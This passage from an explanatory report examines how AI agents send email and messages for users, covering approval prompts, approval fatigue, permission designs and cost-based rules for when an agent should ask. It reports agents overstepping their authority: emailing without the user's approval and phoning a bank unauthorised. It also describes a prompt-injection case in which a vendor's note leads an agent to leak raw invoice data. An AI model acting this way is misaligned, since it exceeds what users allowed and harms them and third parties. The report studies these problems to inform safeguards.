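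Blaming the agent also doesn't fix the harm. The couple may accept that the software double-booked them, but they still need a caterer, and only the person they hired can offer them a refund or ask a colleague to step in. The agent could draft the apology, but the AI label made John seem less warm when he apologised. So a user who wants to repair a relationship after her agent's mistake has a good reason to write the apology herself, even if she leaves everything else to the agent.

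### Teachers who answer for messages to parents

Teachers are a useful test case because they answer to students and parents for whatever they send, no matter who drafted it. The 13 teachers interviewed for *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* discussed messages to parents. Two used no AI, and two used it only for ideas or checking. Three accepted AI drafts that they would edit or review, and one gave different answers for different messages. The interviews didn't establish a position for the other five.

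Being accountable for a message evidently doesn't stop every teacher from delegating it. The teachers were also accountable for all their other work, including the lesson plans and quizzes that most of them were happy to let AI draft, so accountability alone can't explain why they delegated some tasks and kept others. The researchers attribute much of the difference to whether teachers could check the result against a clear standard, such as a textbook or an answer key. Teachers have no such standard for a message telling a particular family that their son is falling behind.

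Some teachers worried less about errors than about how using AI would look. One expected parents who discovered AI-written messages to conclude that the school didn't care about their child. Another kept emotional conversations and meetings with parents face to face. The researchers didn't interview any parents, so they couldn't check the first teacher's prediction.

Two people in the study described what they did after AI made a mistake they would have had to answer for. One teacher generated a twelve-question test and found that only three or four questions matched the textbook. He kept using AI for tests but checked each one against the book. A vice-principal banned teachers from using ChatGPT after an AI-assisted answer contradicted the textbook. The teachers kept using it informally, and administrators used it for their own work.

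### Does liability make people take tasks back?

Of these cases, the vice-principal's ban comes closest to someone taking work back because of accountability. But the vice-principal was taking it back on behalf of other people, who didn't comply. The ban also followed an error, so it doesn't show that accountability alone would have led to it.

A business owner described by Desai and Riedl reacted more like the teacher with the test. He used AI for customer service, and when it quoted the wrong prices, he honoured them at his own expense. He kept the software and tested it repeatedly to prevent more errors. For a growing company, the occasional loss was presumably cheaper than hiring people to answer every customer.

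Siegler's concern about answering for messages kept him from delegating the writing in the first place. He turns down every email his agents draft, although he doesn't think the drafts are bad. He wants to know what the AI is telling people in his name and what he is "signing up for". He also finds reviewing drafts tedious. Over the same few months, he came to trust the agents to sort his inbox, stopped double-checking it, and delegated more and more of the reading.

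None of this shows that liability causes people to take tasks back, and no study seems to have measured whether it does. The few cases where people acted suggest that they add checks or never hand over the task. Stanton did disconnect her email, but she objected that the agent hadn't asked her.

Most users probably know little about the legal rules, so the rules can hardly influence them until something goes wrong. Few will ever be sued over an email, but many more will have to deal with an angry client or a hurt friend. If people do take back these tasks because they must answer for the messages, embarrassment is likely a bigger cause than legal liability.

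Researchers could separate the effect of legal and financial liability from that of having to face the customer by comparing self-employed people with employees who use the same agent for similar customers. Both groups would have to face the customer after a mistake, but the self-employed would also pay for it, while an employee's company normally would. If liability matters, the self-employed should be more likely than employees to withdraw the agent's permission to send messages after a costly error. The researchers would have to exclude cases where the employer changed the settings, because a company that pays for an agent's mistakes can take the task back even if the employee would rather keep delegating it.

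The people who receive the messages can also refuse to deal with an agent. Vogel reports that in October 2026 major financial institutions found personal agents operating inside customers' online accounts, and that one agent had phoned a bank to file a complaint without authorisation. The chief executive of Schwab said the firm was blocking unauthorised agents. A customer whose bank does this has to make her own calls again, even if she was willing to take responsibility for what her agent said.

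## How well approval prompts protect users

Making the agent ask before sending a message would have satisfied the students who wished OpenClaw had sought their approval before emailing a professor, and it would have met Stanton's complaint. But an approval prompt stops unwanted messages only if the user reads the request and is prepared to refuse it. She could approve every message individually and still let through many that she would have stopped if she had thought about them.

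### An experiment with three permission designs

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three ways of controlling an agent. In August 2026, 113 US residents who worked outside the software industry each supervised an AI assistant through the same simulated day of email, calendar and travel tasks. Of the 18 actions the assistant attempted, 11 were necessary for what the user had asked, such as sending an RSVP to a dinner host. The other seven were overreach: phoning the airport to confirm a flight, adding $12 travel insurance, buying a $25 lounge pass, permanently deleting an old timesheet, reading bank transactions, reading private messages, and posting publicly that the user was going travelling.

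One group of 34 people had to allow or deny each of the 18 actions. For a group of 44, an AI model screened the actions, let eight run and referred the other ten to the user. The remaining 35 people set standing permissions before the day began. They chose "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five harmless actions, such as searching the inbox, fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

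| Design | Prompts per person | Time spent on permissions | Overreach blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| User approves each action | 18.0 | 142 seconds | 59.6% |
| Model screens actions | 10.0 | 120 seconds | 53.9% |
| User sets standing permissions | 10.9 | 129 seconds, including setting the rules | 39.6% |

After statistical adjustment, standing permissions blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approving each action, with a margin of error of 12 points. They blocked 14.5 points less than model screening, but that difference was no longer reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Most necessary actions went ahead in all three groups, so no design did well simply by blocking everything.

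Even in the best result, two in five overreach actions went through, each with a user's approval. The 53.9% reflects users' decisions rather than the model's screening, because the model referred all seven overreach actions to the user, and users approved 46% of them.

Participants who could set standing permissions mostly used them to postpone the decision. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, including 31 of the 35 rules on sending or publishing, and 16 people chose it for all four categories. They later approved about two thirds of the overreach actions they were asked about (133 of 199). Another 15 ran automatically because the user had allowed that category.

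The approval rate is high partly because people who had chosen "never" didn't see a prompt, so those who saw one were probably more permissive. This can't be the whole explanation, because even if participants had refused every overreach action that didn't reach a prompt, the group would still have approved 54% of overreach actions, compared with 40% among people who were asked about every action. Yan can't identify the other causes. Perhaps people who have set their own rules assume that whatever reaches them is probably fine.

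Participants felt about equally in control under all three designs, so a user who approves many things she never asked for may see no reason to take back any tasks.

### How people treated the messages

Two of the overreach actions, the call to the airport and the public post, involved contacting other people. Between 84% and 100% of those asked about the call approved it, depending on the design. The post had the lowest approval rate of the seven actions in every group: 20.6% among people asked to approve each action, 29.5% with model screening, and 48.4% with standing permissions. Participants evidently cared less about whether an action reached somebody else than about who that was and what they would learn. A public post could tell a burglar that the house is empty, whereas the airport already knows about the flight.

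Still, 15 of the 31 people with an "ask" rule approved a post they hadn't requested. Even if the other four people in that group had all refused it, the approval rate would have been 43%, about twice the rate among people who approved each action.

The day also included three messages the user had requested: the RSVP, a note to a roommate and a meeting invitation to a colleague. The screening model let the assistant send all three without asking, but referred the airport call and the public post to the user. It distinguished requested messages from unrequested ones, at least in a script where the difference was clear.

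Before the simulated day, Yan asked participants whether an assistant should send a message on its own if they had told it to contact "a specific person you named". Yan also asked whether the assistant should publish an update about them that they hadn't requested. Yan reports these answers only combined with those for the other categories, so the experiment doesn't show how many people would let an agent message a named person without a final check.

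A single rule for all sending is awkward because someone who would answer "automatically" to one of the two questions and "never" to the other can't express both, though "ask" is a reasonable compromise. Across the four categories, participants gave different answers to the paired questions in 66 of 140 cases, and 53 of those became "ask" rules, so more precise categories might have led to fewer "ask" rules. But in another 52 cases, participants had answered "ask" to both questions, and 51 of those became "ask" rules.

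### Whether the approvals were mistakes

Yan counts an action as overreach if the original task didn't require it. But a user who sees and accepts an offer of $12 insurance has authorised the purchase, and many people would call the offer a helpful suggestion. On this view, the prompts worked as they should, and the low blocking rates show only that participants liked some of the extras.

The airport call fits this objection well, since almost everyone approved it and it could do them little harm. For the other six actions, approval falls to 32% among people asked to approve each action, 40% with model screening and 61% with standing permissions. Many of these approvals may also have been reasonable.

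The best evidence that some approvals were inattentive comes from participants who approved things they had earlier said an assistant should never do. Participants with an "ask" rule saw 56 such requests. They approved 24, and 17 of the 35 participants did so at least once. Some may have changed their minds when they saw the details, because a $12 charge sounds less alarming than an unspecified "optional add-on". The study can't distinguish these changes of mind from inattention.

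The whole day was scripted, and no participant could lose money or embarrass themselves. In real use, people might guard their own bank records more carefully, or pay less attention to the eighteenth prompt on a busy afternoon. The study also has a single author, and nobody seems to have replicated it.

Recruitment is also a concern because Yan assigned new participants only to standing permissions after the first 100 submissions, so part of that group wasn't randomly assigned. Among the earlier participants, the gap between standing permissions and approving each action was slightly larger, at 25.0 points, but only 16 of them were in the standing permissions group, compared with 34 and 44 in the others. Chance would rarely produce such a small group if the random assignment was meant to be even. More people may have given up when they had to set rules first, in which case those who stayed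 could differ from the other participants.

### Asking first, or acting and then telling

An agent could also act first and tell the user afterwards. Oh, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Proactive Agents*, asked 30 students and professionals familiar with AI to judge agents that either asked first or acted first. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to always get confirmation before adding a language review session to the calendar. On day 2 the agent asks and waits. On day 4 it adds a session and a reminder, then reports what it has done. The session is correct and doesn't clash with anything.

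When two agents did equally good work, participants chose the one that respected the user's stated wish in 88.3% of comparisons. Some users wanted to approve actions first, and others wanted the agent to act without asking. Trust fell by an average of 1.86 points on a five-point scale when an agent stopped respecting the user's wish, and rose by 1.27 points when it started again. In the scenarios where an agent complied, lapsed and then complied again, trust began at 4.43 and ended at 3.43, even though participants considered the final action entirely appropriate.

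Participants were much more forgiving of an unnecessary question than of a missing one. When the user required approval, they chose an agent that asked but did incomplete work over one that did complete work without asking in 68.3% of comparisons. When the user had fully delegated the task, they chose an agent that did incomplete work without asking over one that asked needlessly but did complete work in only 15.0% of comparisons. Their tolerance for needless questions had limits, though. One participant wrote, "I stopped trusting it after it asked the user again twice."

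Participants reacted to scenarios about somebody else's wishes. They chose the obedient agent about as often when they would have wanted something different themselves (90.6%) as when they agreed with the user (85.7%). The survey therefore shows that people expect an agent to keep to the arrangement, but it doesn't show how many would ask for approval prompts. The results support using prompts to keep the trust of users who have requested them. The survey didn't test whether users read what they approve.

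### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the tendency to pay less attention to requests after approving many of them. The best current data are on coding agents. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of its coding agent's permission prompts.

A 97% approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness, because a careful user would approve that many requests if 97% of them were harmless. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, so they don't approve everything, although rejecting a plan may often just be a way to ask for changes.

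Anthropic also ran a controlled test with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one ordinary prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in the session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. For comparison, the careless reviewer in the earlier calculation caught 20% of faulty emails.

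The decline is consistent with fatigue, but the testers who reached 50 prompts may have clicked fastest from the start. The early figure is more worrying, because about five in six dangerous commands got through when testers had seen too few prompts to be fatigued. Reducing the number of prompts therefore wouldn't solve most of the problem.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, since the same article announces that automatic review is replacing prompts as the default. The article reports that the automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own projects at risk. An email to a colleague is easier to understand than a line of code, and its sender has more to lose, so people probably catch a larger share of bad emails than of bad commands. No one seems to have published measurements of how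 attention to email prompts changes over weeks of use.

The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described the same habit. They became less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts, and sometimes skipped the review when they were in a hurry. A long run of approvals is therefore poor evidence that a user trusts an agent. An email assistant that offered to stop asking after 50 approvals in a row might get permanent permission from someone who had merely stopped reading.

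Other users turn the prompts off. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports about agents working with files. User review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 of those the user had let the agent act without prompts. Prompts can therefore lead people to give an agent more authority than they would otherwise have chosen, rather than take the task back.

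Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes Kai, an engineer who dislikes clicking "approve" and lets the automatic reviewer handle all his coding. He took back approval only for work that reached other teams: when the agent reviews colleagues' code on his behalf, he checks each review himself. This is a customer story that the vendor chose to publish, but it describes what someone did in a real job.

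### What the prompt shows

A user can't catch a problem that the prompt doesn't show. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A malicious note from a vendor leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is right and the file name looks ordinary, so the request seems fine.

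Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers make 12 decisions each about requests like this, half of them unsafe. With a conventional prompt, participants approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. This fell to 43.3% when the prompt gave the exact details of the action, and to 32.5% when it also included the user's original instructions and a full log of what the agent had done. The last version had the same information as the log, but connected the relevant steps in a plain statement: "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows." With this version, participants approved 24.2% of the unsafe requests.

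Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The plain statement's further gain over the log could be due to chance. Participants also approved slightly fewer safe requests with the plain statement (85.8%) than with the conventional prompt (91.7%).

Better prompts took longer to read. The median was 33 seconds with the plain statement and 16 with the conventional prompt. For a user who reviews 40 messages a week, that would mean about 22 minutes instead of 11. The extra time seems worthwhile for an email to an auditor but not for "Tuesday works for me", and this is a reason to give more detail only where it is likely to matter.

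The useful line in the prompt for the email to three lawyers would have been "These three people will see one another's addresses." Current prompts don't always show even the message. In June 2026, the reviewer in TechRadar's *I sent an email without opening Gmail thanks to ChatGPT's new feature* had to click "Details" to read the exact email before allowing it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that some agents have shown the prompt "Allow this action?" with no context.

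People may also be less vigilant with their own email than they were in these experiments, where bad requests were common. Half of the requests were bad in Hossain's study, as were 7 of the 18 in Yan's. Anthropic's testers, who faced one dangerous command in a whole session, did far worse. The tasks were too different for a direct comparison, but people generally find rare faults harder to spot, and most of an agent's emails will be fine.

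### What current assistants do before they send

The table summarises the rules in OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, Inbox Zero's *Security, Permissions, and AI* and a guide from Microsoft. The rules for ChatGPT's access to Apple Messages and Claude's access to Gmail come from iClarified (2026) and TechRadar's *I would rather use my own head than to let Claude reply*, which describe the makers' documentation.

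| Product | Before it sends | How the user can avoid prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT with connected apps | Asks, depending on the permission level; sending is among the actions that may need extra review | "Always allow" or "Allow all actions", for some apps and accounts |
| ChatGPT with Apple Messages | Asks the user to approve the message and its recipients | "Always allow" for one chat |
| Claude with Gmail (August 2026) | Asks by default | Switch approval off; in organisations, administrators decide whether members can |
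| Claude in Chrome, newer side panel | An automatic check reviews each action and sometimes refers it to the user | "Skip all approvals" |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot plugins | Asks before sending data to the plugin | "Always allow", normally for reading data and not for changing it |
| Inbox Zero, an email assistant | Asks when the user gives an instruction in chat | Enable a rule, which then runs automatically |

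Not every assistant could send emails. In June 2026, TechRadar's reviewer asked Gemini to send one, and it replied that it could only help with a draft.

These rules change quickly. OpenAI now describes settings that let some users turn off ChatGPT's prompts, which Michael and Roesner had found impossible in its chat mode a few months earlier. The permission for Apple Messages is unusually precise because it can apply to a single chat, so a user can let ChatGPT text her partner freely and still approve every message to her landlord. OpenAI warns that letting ChatGPT send messages without approval removes the final review.

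An approval can also cover much more than one message. Inbox Zero asks users for confirmation before its chat assistant creates a rule that can contact other people. The rule then runs without further confirmation, so users are approving emails before they are written. The company recommends testing new rules on recent messages first, which at least shows users what the rule would have done.

In October 2026, Anthropic announced that automatic review would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its individual and team plans. It did not say in the announcement whether sending through Gmail would keep its own prompt. For consequential work in Chrome, including "messages sent as you", Anthropic advises users to watch closely and review what Claude does, or to consider approving actions manually. With automatic review as the default, users have to remember to take these precautions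 themselves.

An automatic reviewer doesn't get tired, and the one in Yan's experiment recognised every unrequested action. But it would probably be much less useful for catching a promise the user can't keep or a joke that will upset her sister, because she may be the only one who can recognise them. Michael and Roesner also found that users often had little or no control over such reviewers, and that the main alternative was a stream of prompts.

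OpenAI and Anthropic are stricter about purchases than about messages. According to OpenAI's *Release notes*, users of its personal agents must review each purchase through ChatGPT Wallet and authorise it with biometrics such as a face or fingerprint scan. Anthropic bars Claude in Chrome, in any mode, from making purchases or permanently deleting emails, but not from sending emails. Yet a message can't be undone once the recipient has read it, whereas a shop may refund a mistaken purchase.

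Delayed sending could reduce the number of prompts while leaving users some time to stop a message. Gmail already lets people cancel an email for up to 30 seconds after they press send. The permission guides from OpenAI, Anthropic and Inbox Zero describe no such delay for messages an agent sends. Yan suggests a short countdown for reversible actions, during which the user could cancel.

With a countdown, the agent sends the message unless the user stops it, whereas an approval prompt holds the message until she approves it. This would suit a user who is at her desk watching the agent work, but a 30-second countdown doesn't protect her from an email that goes out while she is asleep. Holding overnight messages until morning would give her time to read them, but some replies would be late, and a plumber who needed an answer by seven may have taken another job.

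## Which messages an agent could send without asking

Users approve much of what an agent shows them, so it should ask only about messages where the answer could matter. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that made a similar choice. It read each email its user opened and estimated whether she would want to schedule something. It could then open her calendar and fill in an appointment, ask whether she wanted that, or do nothing.

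### When software should act, ask or do nothing

Horvitz treats this as a choice made without knowing what the user wants. G is a goal the user may have (here, scheduling), E is the evidence (the text of the email), and p(G|E) is the probability that she has the goal, given that evidence. A means that the program acts, and ¬ means "not". Each outcome has a utility, a number from 0 to 1 for how good it is for the user:

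- u(A,G): the program acts, and she wanted it to
- u(A,¬G): the program acts, but she didn't want it to
- u(¬A,G): the program does nothing, though she wanted help
- u(¬A,¬G): the program does nothing, and she wanted nothing

The expected utility of each option, eu, is the average of its two outcomes, weighted by how likely they are. With p as shorthand for p(G|E):

eu(A) = p × u(A,G) + (1 − p) × u(A,¬G)

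eu(¬A) = p × u(¬A,G) + (1 − p) × u(¬A,¬G)

Acting and not acting have equal expected utility at a threshold probability, p*. If H is the harm of acting when the user doesn't want it, u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G), and B is the benefit of acting when she does, u(A,G) − u(¬A,G), then p* = H / (H + B). The program should act whenever p(G|E), the probability that she wants the action given the evidence, is above p*.

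Asking the user, which Horvitz calls dialog (D), adds the utilities u(D,G) and u(D,¬G). A question is usually worse than simply acting if she wants help, and better than acting if she doesn't. There are then two thresholds. Below p*¬A,D the program should do nothing, above p*D,A it should act, and between them it should ask. These utilities are invented to show how it works:

| | She wants it | She doesn't want it |
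|---|---|---|
| Act | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Do nothing | 0.2 | 0.9 |

If the program couldn't ask, p* would be 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.8) = 0.5. If it can ask, p*¬A,D is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.6) = 0.25 and p*D,A is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. So it should ask whenever the probability is between 25% and 75%.

LookOut's mistakes were cheap, because the user could close the calendar or correct the appointment before saving it. A message sent by mistake can be far worse. If the gap between an unwanted action and an unwanted question were 6 instead of 0.6, the threshold for acting would rise to 6 / 6.2, or about 97%. (The scale would no longer run from 0 to 1, but only the gaps matter.)

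### A rule for messages

Horvitz's program was unsure whether the user wanted anything done. An email agent often knows that she wants a message sent, but not whether this particular draft is right. A rule for messages therefore needs different quantities, with the costs measured in minutes of the user's time:

- q: the chance that the message is faulty
- r: the catch rate
- L: the loss if a faulty message goes out
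- d: the cost to the user of being acted for without approval, even if the message is fine
- c: the cost of being asked

Embarrassment doesn't come in minutes, but a user can ask herself how long she would work to avoid it.

If the agent sends the message without asking, the expected cost is q × L + d. If it asks, she pays c every time, but only the faults she misses go out, so the expected cost is c + q × (1 − r) × L. Asking is cheaper when

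q × r × L + d > c

The left side is the average saving from asking. Suppose 2% of drafts are faulty (q = 0.02), she catches 60% of those (r = 0.6), and reading a draft takes half a minute (c = 0.5).

| Message | L | d | q × r × L + d | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A price for a client | 200 | 0 | 2.4 | Ask |
| A note to a plumber | 5 | 0 | 0.06 | Send |
| The same note, from a user who minds not being asked | 5 | 1 | 1.06 | Ask |

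With d at zero, the agent should ask whenever a faulty message would lose her more than about 42 minutes. For the plumber's note, it should ask once d passes 0.44 minutes, or about 26 seconds. For anyone who feels as Stanton did about her unapproved email, d would easily exceed that. A standing permission should lower d, because the user has approved that kind of message in advance, though the student who told OpenClaw to send the email still wanted to see it first.

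Under the rule, an agent whose user catches only 20% of faults should ask her only when L exceeds 125 minutes. This makes some sense because her approval is less useful, but it gives the people who miss the most faults the fewest chances to catch one. Better prompts or a more reliable agent would help them more than following the rule strictly.

L is also an average, and rare disasters can dominate it. If 99% of faults in a kind of message cause a loss of 5 minutes and 1% cause a loss of 100 hours, the average is about 65 minutes. The left side is then 0.78, and the agent should ask, even though nearly every fault would be trivial. L should also include harm to other people, or the rule will give no weight to leaking a friend's secret.

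Nobody has measured these quantities for everyday email, and an agent is a poor judge of its own q and L. An agent that has misunderstood who is allowed to know what will probably think a harmful message is harmless. The rule is therefore more useful to a person deciding on standing permissions than to an agent deciding message by message. Horvitz's LookOut gave users this kind of control by letting them set the two thresholds themselves.

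### What a question costs

Questions are more disruptive at some times than at others. Horvitz had LookOut wait before offering help, because users wanted time to read the email first, and more time for longer emails. Oh and colleagues found that participants accepted correct but unrequested help in only 26.7% of cases when it competed with their ongoing work. They accepted help prepared overnight in 97.8% of cases, even when it needed correcting the next morning. Some of that gap may exist because the daytime help also used up computing power. Still, ten drafts waiting at nine in the morning are probably less disruptive than ten interruptions, as long as the messages can wait.

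Whether an agent should ask before acting can depend on the penalty for asking. In *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, a 2026 paper, a robot that has failed at a task can act on its own diagnosis or ask a person first. If the penalty for a question is 1 unit, the robot should ask whenever its diagnoses are right less than 82% of the time. At 3 units the cut-off falls to 59%, and at 10 units the robot should never ask.

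An agent can sometimes find the answer without interrupting anyone. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) calculates how many times an agent should search without success before asking a person. In one example, it should ask at once if the penalty for submitting a question is up to 1.5 units, after three failed searches if the penalty is 8, and after six if it is 60. An email agent that doesn't know whether its user is free on Thursday should check her calendar before asking her.

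### Messages that approval doesn't fix

The rule fails for messages that matter because they are the sender's own work. Let a be what a message loses by coming from an agent. This loss is the same whether or not the user approves the draft:

- sending without asking costs q × L + d + a
- asking costs c + q × (1 − r) × L + a

Because *a* appears in both, it cancels out and can't affect the choice, however large it is. Applying the rule would therefore lead to an approval prompt even for wedding vows.

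Only a third option, leaving the message to the person, avoids the loss. Suppose a letter to a bereaved friend would take the user 15 minutes to write, and she considers the loss, a, equivalent to an hour of her time. Approving a draft is then worse for her than writing the letter herself, because the loss and the time spent on approval add up to more than 60 minutes. If recipients value effort, this comparison even overstates the burden of writing, since the 15 minutes are part of what she gives her friend.

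The third answer, leaving the message to the user, is also right for some messages where authenticity hardly matters, because the stakes are too high for a quick check. Suppose writing a message takes the user five minutes and she would make no mistakes. With the earlier numbers, asking loses her an average of 0.5 + 0.008 × L minutes, which is more than five when L is above about 560 minutes. So the agent should send the message if L is below 42 minutes, ask if it is between 42 and 560, and otherwise leave the message to her. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) proves a similar result for agents deciding whether to rely on stored information that may be false. A check is worthwhile only in a middle range of stakes, and only if it is easy and reliable enough. Above that range, no result from the check would make acting worth the risk.

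*CATWAY* (2026), a paper about robots, considers three options: carrying out an instruction, asking about it, or refusing it. The penalty for carrying out an unsafe instruction is 18 units higher than for asking about it, while asking about a clear instruction adds only 1 unit to the penalty for carrying it out. If every instruction is either unsafe or clear, the robot should ask once the chance that it is unsafe passes about 5%. Refusal suits a dangerous instruction, but when a user wants to write to a grieving friend, the agent can instead find the address and the date of the funeral and let the user write the message herself.

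### Seven messages

The answers below are judgements, and no study has tested them. They assume a user who doesn't much mind being acted for.

| Message | Answer | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting a colleague's meeting invitation | Send | Ask if she would have to travel, pay or cancel something else |
| Telling a courier to leave a parcel next door | Send | Ask if the note contains a door code or shows that the house is empty |
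| "Running ten minutes late" to a friend | Send | Ask if it gives a reason or her location |
| Asking three firms for quotes | Ask | Send if she has already approved the wording and separate emails |
| Complaining to a company | Ask | Leave it to her if she has to go on dealing with the person she is complaining about |
| Condolences | Leave it to her | Ask if an organisation is sending a formal notice |
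| An apology | Leave it to her | Ask if a business is apologising for a late delivery |

Whether the agent should send the calendar reply without asking depends on how many people a mistake would affect. If the agent accepts the wrong time for a chat between two people and each wastes 15 minutes, L is 30 and the rule gives 0.36, so the agent should send it. If eight people each waste half an hour, L is 240 and the rule gives 2.88, so the agent should check with the user before sending the same one-word reply.

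"Running ten minutes late" is a good message to delegate because asking the user first is especially impractical. She may be driving, and if she takes ten minutes to answer, the message is useless. Her friend wants to know when to expect her and probably doesn't care who typed it. But an agent that uses her location to tell that she is late might also reveal that she is still at the clinic.

A request for quotes looks just as routine, but it may be addressed wrongly, as happened with the three lawyers. Having the user approve a rule once, such as "always write to competing firms separately", would do more good than having them approve each email.

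An agent should ask a customer what she wants before it drafts a complaint to a company, because the complaint contains decisions, such as whether she wants a refund or a replacement and whether she is prepared to cancel. An agent that guesses may settle for less than she wanted or accuse someone of something that didn't happen. The company has little reason to care whether she wrote the complaint herself. A complaint to a neighbour is different, because she will still be living next door afterwards.

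A condolence or personal apology needs the sender's own thought, but some people can't easily put theirs into words. Someone apologising in a language she barely speaks might tell the agent exactly what she is sorry for and have it translate. The agent can then reasonably ask her to approve the translation, because the thought is hers and she might send nothing without help.

### Why a model that saves time doesn't fit sent messages

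Many messages come at the end of a longer job, such as comparing venues and then writing to one of them. An agent has to decide when to check with the user along the way. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) built a model for this decision. They first watched eight people use commercial agents that showed the result only after finishing the whole task. Seven disliked having to wait until the end. When something was wrong, participants usually looked through the steps from the start for the first error, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid everything from there.

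The model chooses the checks that minimise the total expected time. For each place where the next check could go, it adds up three things:

- the time the user needs to look at the result
- the expected time for the rest of the task if everything is right so far, multiplied by the chance of that
- for each step where the first error might be, the time to find it, correct it, redo the work and finish, multiplied by the chance that the error is there

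The model starts from the last step and works backwards. In one example, five steps succeed 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85% of the time. Once the user has confirmed the first step, the model schedules a check after every remaining step except the fourth.

Zhou and colleagues tested the model with 48 people, who supervised a simulated agent as it shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Tasks took an average of 229 seconds with the model's checks and 265 with a single check at the end, a saving of 13.54%. Of the participants, 39 (81%) preferred the intermediate checks. Almost all the saving came from tasks with early errors, where the checks cut the time by about 29%. When errors came late, the checks added 4.5% to the time.

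Participants encountered errors in six of their seven trials, and the researchers designed their model for an agent that would finish only about a third of tasks without a mistake. Today's agents are often more reliable, so the checks would save less time. Participants had tried both arrangements when they gave their preference, but they had no stake in the result.

The model suits this kind of work because everything in it can be redone. If the agent puts the wrong item in a basket, the user loses only the time it takes to notice, remove it and add the right one. But if the third of five steps is sending an invitation, a model based only on time might not include a check until the fifth step, because sending a corrected invitation takes seconds. By then the client would have read in the original invitation that the meeting is about her contract ending.

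Two of the model's other assumptions also fit messages badly. One is that results are clearly right or wrong, which isn't true of a letter to a friend. The other is that a user who checks will see any error, but in 5 of the 40 trials with the first eight participants, the participant missed one.

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the main problem, which is that an error can do more harm than wasting time, as when an email goes to the wrong recipient. They suggest mandatory checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent seems. An email agent could use their model for preparatory work, such as finding venues and comparing prices, and apply a separate rule to sending messages.

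### Draft-only mode for everything

Some people would reject this sorting and let agents write only drafts. The advantages are that nobody has to estimate q or L, the agent never gets to decide that a message is harmless, and the email provider can enforce the limit by withholding permission to send.

Many users seem to want something close to this. The students studied by Pochampally and colleagues strongly agreed that they preferred to approve important actions (a mean of 4.60 out of 5). Respondents to the survey by Wheeler and colleagues trusted a team of a human and an AI more than an AI alone (3.43 against 3.02 out of 5). In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 58.9% of software practitioners went further and said they would never give an agent access to email or other personal information, which would prevent it from even drafting replies. But the questions were about assistants for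 software work, which seldom need access to email.

The main objection to reviewing every message is the time it takes. Suppose a user has 40 messages a week, three quarters of them trivial (L = 5) and the rest serious (L = 200). Over a year, she spends 13 hours reviewing 1,560 trivial messages, which prevents about an hour and a half of harm. Those reviews may also make her less careful. If her catch rate for serious messages falls from 60% to 40%, the extra faults she misses cause nearly seven more hours of harm.

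A user who dislikes having an agent act for her would still benefit from reviewing the trivial messages. If d is one minute, reviewing them spares her the equivalent of 26 hours of discomfort a year, which is more than she loses. Draft-only mode therefore suits people who want the final say over everything, but as a default it wastes the time of those who don't. It also doesn't stop her from delegating a condolence, since she can approve one as easily as a note to a courier.

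### Permission by type of action

A second approach is to approve kinds of action in advance. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) points out that institutions already delegate by approving rules instead of every decision. On this view, an agent may act freely when an action is of an approved kind, but must ask in borderline cases. If the action falls outside what was approved, the agent passes the matter to someone else or does nothing. The more serious the action, the more certain the agent must be that it is allowed.

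According to OpenAI's *Operator System Card*, the company sorted the actions of its early browser agent by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse the harm. OpenAI's current guide for developers divides actions into three groups. The user must take over for a few, such as the last step of changing a password. The agent must always ask immediately before others, including deleting data, making a payment or sending anything to a third party in the user's name. For the third group, which includes logging in to a site and uploading a file, the user's original request can be enough permission.

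This is simple and cautious, but it treats a note to a courier the same as a complaint. OpenAI's own settings for ChatGPT are looser, since some let users allow messages without approval. A more useful type would specify the recipient and the content as well as the action. "Accept or decline colleagues' invitations, without adding any text" is narrow enough to keep L small, because such a reply can't reveal a secret or promise a discount.

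*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes giving agents default standing permissions for routine, low-stakes tasks that are easy to reverse. For messages, requiring reversibility seems too strict. An agent can't take back a "running ten minutes late" message, but a mistake in one would do little harm.

Narrow message types need more settings, and Pochampally and colleagues warn that people faced with too many may allow or forbid everything. Most of the rules in Yan's experiment told the agent to ask first, which suggests that users also put off the decision when the categories are too broad. Even a well-chosen type can miss something that only the user knows. For example, an agent could treat an invitation to "a quick chat" as routine when the colleague who sent it has just filed a grievance against the user.

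### Autonomy that grows with a good record

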